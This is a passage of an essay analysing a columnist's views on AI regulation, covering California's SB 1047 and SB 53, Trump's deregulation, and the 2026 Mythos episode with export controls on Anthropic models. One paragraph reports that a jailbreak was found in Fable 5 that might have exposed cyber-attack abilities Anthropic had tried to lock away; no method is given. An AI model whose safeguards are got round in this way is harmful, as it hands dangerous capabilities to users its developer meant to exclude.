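Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. They argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of models rather than their development, and OpenAI added that the federal government should handle weapons risks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly building an AI start-up, feared that nobody would build on an open model that its maker might have to shut down. The amendments partly addressed her concern by exempting copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement.

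Anthropic gave the amended bill measured support and thought serious misuse might be one to three years away. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, also backed it. Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation" because it let companies design their own safety plans.

The argument split Democrats too. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed the bill, but Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two prominent California Democrats in Congress, opposed it. Lofgren said that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to write into law, and that legislators should deal with demonstrable problems such as deepfakes and discrimination. Thornhill's forecast was about Washington, where party control was divided, but a bill on frontier AI evidently did not need Republican opposition to fail.

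The fight over California's SB 1047 also bears on Naughton's suspicion that big companies want regulation to protect their dominance. Three of the biggest companies fought the bill, and its $100mn threshold exempted small developers. Thornhill conceded in his September 2026 column that Naughton's worry might be partly justified. But he replied that nobody would let drug companies sell untested medicines just because licensing made life hard for their competitors, and that specialised AI companies would have little trouble meeting safety rules. His comparison supports some kind of testing but doesn't settle how much, since drug licensing is far stricter than anything in SB 1047.

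### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill judged models by cost and size. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting or handle sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities.

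He was right that the bill missed small models. Biden's order had set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. That is a reason to add rules for dangerous small models, but it doesn't show that the largest ones need none. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that it would mainly have made anyone spending $100mn on a model write, publish and follow a safety plan.

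Supporters also rejected the emphasis on high-risk settings. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) argued that a general-purpose model can't be confined to one industry, and gave the example of a document-translation model that ends up controlling a power grid. That example is weak, because a rule on high-risk settings could apply to whoever connected the model to the grid. A better example is a model that helps someone design a pathogen, because this can happen outside any high-risk setting and the developer is best placed to find the problem before release. Newsom's preference resembles the European rules on high-risk uses, which the Commission later moved to postpone while its rules for the largest models went ahead.

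Thornhill seems not to have written a column about SB 1047. Criddle and Hammond wrote the FT's news report on the veto, according to a footnote in a policy brief from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2024). In an editorial to which the Center for AI Policy responded, the FT preferred that Washington write the safety rules, but nothing shows that Thornhill shared this view.

The editorial had a good case in principle, because one national rule would spare companies a different law in every state. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his bill. The Center for AI Policy agreed that federal rules would be better but replied that Congress was bogged down in an election year. If Thornhill's forecast was right, a federal law would take a long time.

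Ball, who was glad to see the bill fail, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the public had seriously debated only one of its major provisions, on liability. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, advised supporters to apply what they had learned to their next attempt. Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Li, and the group recommended an approach based on transparency. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

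SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500mn. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1mn per violation. It leaves out the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the customer checks. Much of what remains is a compulsory version of the 2023 pledges. The bill became law while Trump was looking for ways to preempt state AI rules.

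### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a company spent $150mn in 2024 training a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how the four regimes would have treated it.

| Rules | Would they cover the model? | Main duties | When they applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Yes, if the company had signed and the model was more powerful overall than those already released | Red-teaming, a public report, protected weights, sharing information on risks | From July 2023 for the first signatories, without penalties |
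| Biden's order | Yes, at twice the threshold | Reports to the government on training, security and red-team results | Late January 2024 to 20 January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Yes, on both computation and cost | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, assessment before release, annual audit, incident reports | Never. Would have started in 2025, with audits from 2026 |
| AI Act | Yes, if offered in the EU, at 20 times the threshold | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, notification, risk testing, incident reports, security | From 2 August 2025 for new models, and from 2 August 2027 for models released earlier |

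Cost matters only under SB 1047, the California bill. At $90mn, the same model would have been exempt from that bill but still subject to the other three. The bill measured cost by the market price of the computing used, so salaries would not have counted towards the $100mn threshold, and a company could not have avoided the bill by owning its chips.

The release date matters more. If the company had released the model in late 2024, it would have been obliged to send the American government reports under Biden's executive order and to give the public whatever it had pledged. Even if Newsom had signed SB 1047, its pre-training requirements would have come too late to apply to the model. The EU's AI Act was already law, but the company would have until August 2027 to comply.

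If the company waited until September 2025 to release the model, the order would no longer be in force. The European duties would apply from the day of release, but the Commission could not impose a fine until August 2026.

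## How did he read Trump's turn to deregulation?

On 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked Biden's executive order, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The private venture promised to invest up to $500bn in American AI infrastructure over four years. That week, Thornhill argued in *Trump is becoming the technoking of America* that the AI boom and Trump's re-election had fused into an alternative reality in which technology billionaires behaved like courtiers.

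The title is a joke about Elon Musk, who calls himself the "technoking" of Tesla. Thornhill also had in mind Curtis Yarvin, a blogger with some following on the west coast, who thinks democracy is finished and wants a kind of techno-monarchy. Thornhill suggested that Trump, not Musk, had ended up as the king.

Thornhill gave the revocation of Biden's order one sentence and did not say which safeguards it removed. This is odd, because fourteen months earlier he had called the order far more consequential than the Bletchley Declaration. He was more interested in who stood to gain. He expected Trump to deregulate crypto and reverse Biden's antitrust agenda, which would give the biggest technology companies even freer rein.

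He was right about crypto. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, in February 2025. He was half right about antitrust. Trump scrapped Biden's order on competition that August, but his Justice Department still asked a judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the Federal Trade Commission still took Meta to trial. The government lost on both points.

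Thornhill thought these companies hardly needed the help. He cited a forecast by the research firm Arete that Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together take in more than $2tn in 2025, put $300bn into capital spending and still generate $430bn in free cash flow. That capital spending would be more than twice the average annual investment promised for Stargate. The five companies' actual capital spending was around $400bn.

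### Rivals, lawsuits and Little Tech

Thornhill saw competition as one possible check on the companies even if Washington stood back. Arete's founder, Richard Kramer, told him that the giants could no longer grow by staying out of one another's markets and would start attacking one another's core businesses. That might well limit their profits, but it does nothing for safety and may harm it. In 2023 Thornhill had wanted to end the race between private companies, but in 2025 he treated their rivalry as a restraint. These positions are compatible only because he was asking first about danger and later about market power.

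He also thought the companies might restrain one another in court. Musk was suing OpenAI over what he called its fake humanitarian mission, and Microsoft had testified against Google's search monopoly. Matt Stoller, who writes a newsletter on monopolies, had pointed out that companies, individuals and states can bring antitrust cases without the federal government. But competition law deals with harm to competition, so nobody can use it to stop a company from releasing a model that might help hackers.

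The remaining check was "Little Tech", as venture capitalists led by Marc Andreessen call start-ups. These investors had warned that large companies might use the government to crush small ones. Vice-President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, had supported antitrust action. Thornhill, who founded Sifted, was well placed to notice this group.

Little Tech gained influence but did not do much to check Big Tech. The technology analyst Evans (2025) noted that Trump had hired AI advisers from Silicon Valley start-ups and venture capital, whereas Biden's approach had in effect left AI to the incumbents. One adviser, Sriram Krishnan, came from Andreessen's firm. The investors wanted fewer AI rules, which would spare Google as well as start-ups. A former head of Biden's national AI office wrote in the Financial Times article *How to close AI’s accountability loophole* that Andreessen Horowitz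 and its allies have since put more than $100mn into political spending against state AI rules.

Vance took the same position at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled that he said hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

### Who had the president's ear in 2025?

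Thornhill ended by tentatively suggesting that one of the biggest determinants of technology policy might be who had the most access to the technoking's ear. This is hard to disprove, because after almost any decision somebody turns out to have spoken to the president. But it can be tested against other explanations. A decision that follows a published promise can be explained without a private conversation, while one that changes at the last minute or treats similar companies differently probably can't.

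By that test, access had little to do with Trump's first order on AI. On 23 January 2025 he told agencies to find whatever they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He also asked his advisers for an action plan within 180 days. Industry donors had wanted this deregulation, but the Republican platform had promised months before the election to repeal Biden's order.

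The AI Action Plan followed in July. It was meant to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and spread American AI abroad. Most of its proposals for developers were deregulatory, though it also called for the government's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Access mattered more here because the advisers who shaped the plan came from the investment world, and consumers had less of a voice. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier found little in the plan about the use of AI in lending decisions, after the administration had dismantled the federal bureau that protects borrowers.

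The fight over state laws gives Thornhill better evidence. The industry wanted preemption, in which federal action overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, but Congress refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, and an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed. In December Trump tried to achieve much the same by executive order.

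A president can't repeal a state's law, so Trump put pressure on the states. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue them, and the Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous. The Irish law firm William Fry explained that states with laws on the list would lose their claim to about $21bn left in a $42.5bn federal programme to extend broadband to neglected areas. That money was for purposes other than building networks, such as teaching digital skills. The administration justified this by saying that a patchwork of AI laws would hold back broadband and the services that run on it.

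This order fits both descriptions, because Trump wanted fewer rules on AI and gave the industry something that 99 senators had just declined to give it. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach*, called it blatant industry capture. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* objected that Trump was attacking state laws with no federal framework to replace them. California's SB 53 nevertheless took effect a few weeks later.

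The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and the state then weakened the duties it had planned for systems that help decide who gets a job or a home. Musk had been the largest donor in the 2024 campaign, but the department might have joined the case anyway, since fighting such laws was now federal policy.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for Congress. The Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) described it as light-touch and friendly to innovation. The framework aimed to deregulate, but it is weak evidence for access, because the administration was openly asking for a law that Congress could debate and reject.

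The scale of AI investment may explain much of this record more simply. One official told Semafor, for *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, that Trump's interest in AI grew when he saw the sums involved. A carmaker might promise to invest $5bn or $10bn, and AI companies could promise many times that. If so, the size of the investments mattered as much as the conversations. The two influences can't be separated in the case of Stargate, because the men promising the money were also the ones meeting Trump.

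### How Mythos changed the policy

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave about forty large companies access so they could fix their own software. When Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access, the White House asked it not to. Officials had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for deciding when to try, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but its relations with the administration were already bad.

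Washington then moved towards testing AI models. In early May, Olson (2026) reported in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models. The White House also drafted an order to standardise safety tests before release, while officials argued among themselves. Some wanted to treat AI as the Food and Drug Administration treats a new medicine.

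Trump dropped the order on 21 May. *The drill*, a Substack essay by aninformedcitizen, placed the decision within hours of the planned signing and mentioned reports of last-minute pressure from the industry, which the people named in the reports disputed. If those reports are accurate, this is the clearest case of access politics in the sequence. The timing suggests access politics, but the denials and the open split among officials mean it isn't proved.

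On 2 June Trump signed an order that let companies voluntarily submit models for government review. Neither deregulation nor access describes it well. The order created no duty, so it did not reverse deregulation, but an administration committed to leaving the industry alone would not have offered reviews. Nor is the order clear evidence of access, because a lobby would ask for a voluntary scheme, but a divided White House might also settle on one.

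About ten days later, the administration took the much harsher step of imposing export controls and telling Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic had built Fable 5 for wider release from the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the jailbreak might have given users the cyber abilities that Anthropic had tried to lock away. Kerry (2026) pointed out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the government's action undercut Trump's own plan to sell American AI to the world.

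The controls eased on 26 June, but only for pre-approved American organisations. On the same day OpenAI said it would limit access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a few trusted partners. Dean Ball, the critic of California's SB 1047, had by then served as an AI adviser to Trump. He said in The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* that federal policy had gone in weeks from "implausibly libertarian to increasingly draconian and opaque".

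This was not deregulation. Whether it was access politics depends on how much weight one gives to the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it rejected contract terms, and Trump had called its staff "leftwing nut jobs", as Fortune (2026) recounted. That looks like punishment for being out of favour. But there was a real jailbreak, and OpenAI faced restrictions too, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had stood beside Trump at the Stargate announcement. Trump's favour may have secured OpenAI a managed launch instead of a public embargo.

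Some of the people who had paid for deregulation now wanted rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives told Politico the improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. The executives have an obvious interest in saying so, but the comparison is fair, because Biden's order would have required Anthropic to report on its model and tests, while Trump's controls cut off its foreign users.

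Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans for outside testing of frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases. Altman wanted an American-led international body that would certify companies and countries. Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, supervised by the government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that a plan for such a body, under the SEC, had reached Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

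The industry's access does not seem to have decided policy. Its most powerful people agreed that Washington should regulate frontier models, and in September several of them backed a slowdown, but Trump refused. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported on 14 September that he considered the industry regulated already. The Irish Times' *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI* (2026) quoted him as writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT". Later that month he called AI oversight a "globalist scheme", according to Fortune.

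Trump's refusal fits deregulation and counts against the simple version of Thornhill's claim. One could attribute the refusal to someone else Trump listened to, such as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was calling the warnings irresponsible that month. But nothing shows that Huang changed Trump's mind, and the claim explains very little if any decision can be attributed to someone Trump listens to. Public opinion doesn't account for the decision either. Krugman (2026), in *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?*, cited a poll in which even a quarter of Republicans disapproved of Trump's position.

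The image of Trump as a king in Thornhill's title has held up better than that of the courtiers. In June Trump's officials decided which customers could use particular models, and in September he offered himself as a substitute for a law. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* found it hard to imagine him giving up the power that comes with controlling these models. Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September, and companies then signed up to a voluntary safety pact. Biden had started with a similar voluntary agreement in July 2023.

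### Was it deregulation at all?

Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, thinks "deregulation" is the wrong word. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Nelson (2026) argued in January that Trump was regulating AI heavily by other means. Her examples include the order against state laws, which moved power to Washington, and the administration's use of immigration controls, research funding and investment in private companies. In August 2025, for instance, the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. In her view, the president's discretion had replaced rules that the public could see and challenge.

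If buying shares and refusing visas count as regulation, almost every government regulates almost everything, and the word is too broad to be useful. Her point about discretion is much stronger, and it was confirmed five months later, when the administration restricted Anthropic's models without publishing a standard that other companies could have followed.

In *Winning the AI Race?*, Hine and Floridi (2025) raise a different objection. They see the Action Plan as a continuation of several administrations' efforts to keep America ahead of China. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to open federal land to AI data centres. They consider the plan's culture-war elements new, such as the demand that AI systems bought by the government be ideologically neutral. They also doubt that America can separate its AI industry from China's, because each depends on the other for rare earths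 and semiconductors.

They are persuasive about strategy, but two presidents can share the aim of beating China and disagree about what an AI company owes the public. Trump broke sharply with Biden on that question by no longer requiring developers to report to Washington. The government's testing centre survived but relied on voluntary agreements, and industry sources called it "sidelined", according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

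The lack of these duties may have affected what companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to have safety measures in place before releasing a model. It said that without rules for everyone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That explanation is convenient for Anthropic, but it matches the incentive problem Hogarth described in 2023.

"Deregulation" is accurate for the general duties on developers, which Trump removed and has not replaced. Since the spring of 2026, however, the word has not accurately described how much the government interferes. Thornhill's January column avoids this problem, perhaps by luck, because he used the word only about crypto.

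### Thornhill in 2026

Thornhill had lunch with Amodei in San Francisco in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic revealed Mythos. According to *Right problem, wrong solution* (Browne, 2026), Thornhill wrote that Amodei wanted to be seen as one of the good guys, and that critics noticed how well his principles matched Anthropic's commercial interests. Thornhill had shown the same caution about companies three years earlier, and now applied it to the executive who was asking most loudly for rules.

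A Financial Times column from May would also fit Thornhill's views, but it can't be attributed to him because AI Directory's summary of it is unsigned and names no author. According to that summary, the columnist argued that AI laboratories can't police themselves, and that independent institutions should restrain them without handing control to the state. The paper's editorials can't be counted as his view either. In headlines collected by QOSHE, the Financial Times faulted America in April for trusting the industry to police itself, and in June called the controls on Anthropic capricious.

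In his September column, Thornhill argued that Trump's decision to put speed ahead of safety rules could slow AI down. The events of June support him. Nobody in Washington had settled in advance which abilities made a model too dangerous to sell, or who could stop the sale, and Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its best models almost overnight.
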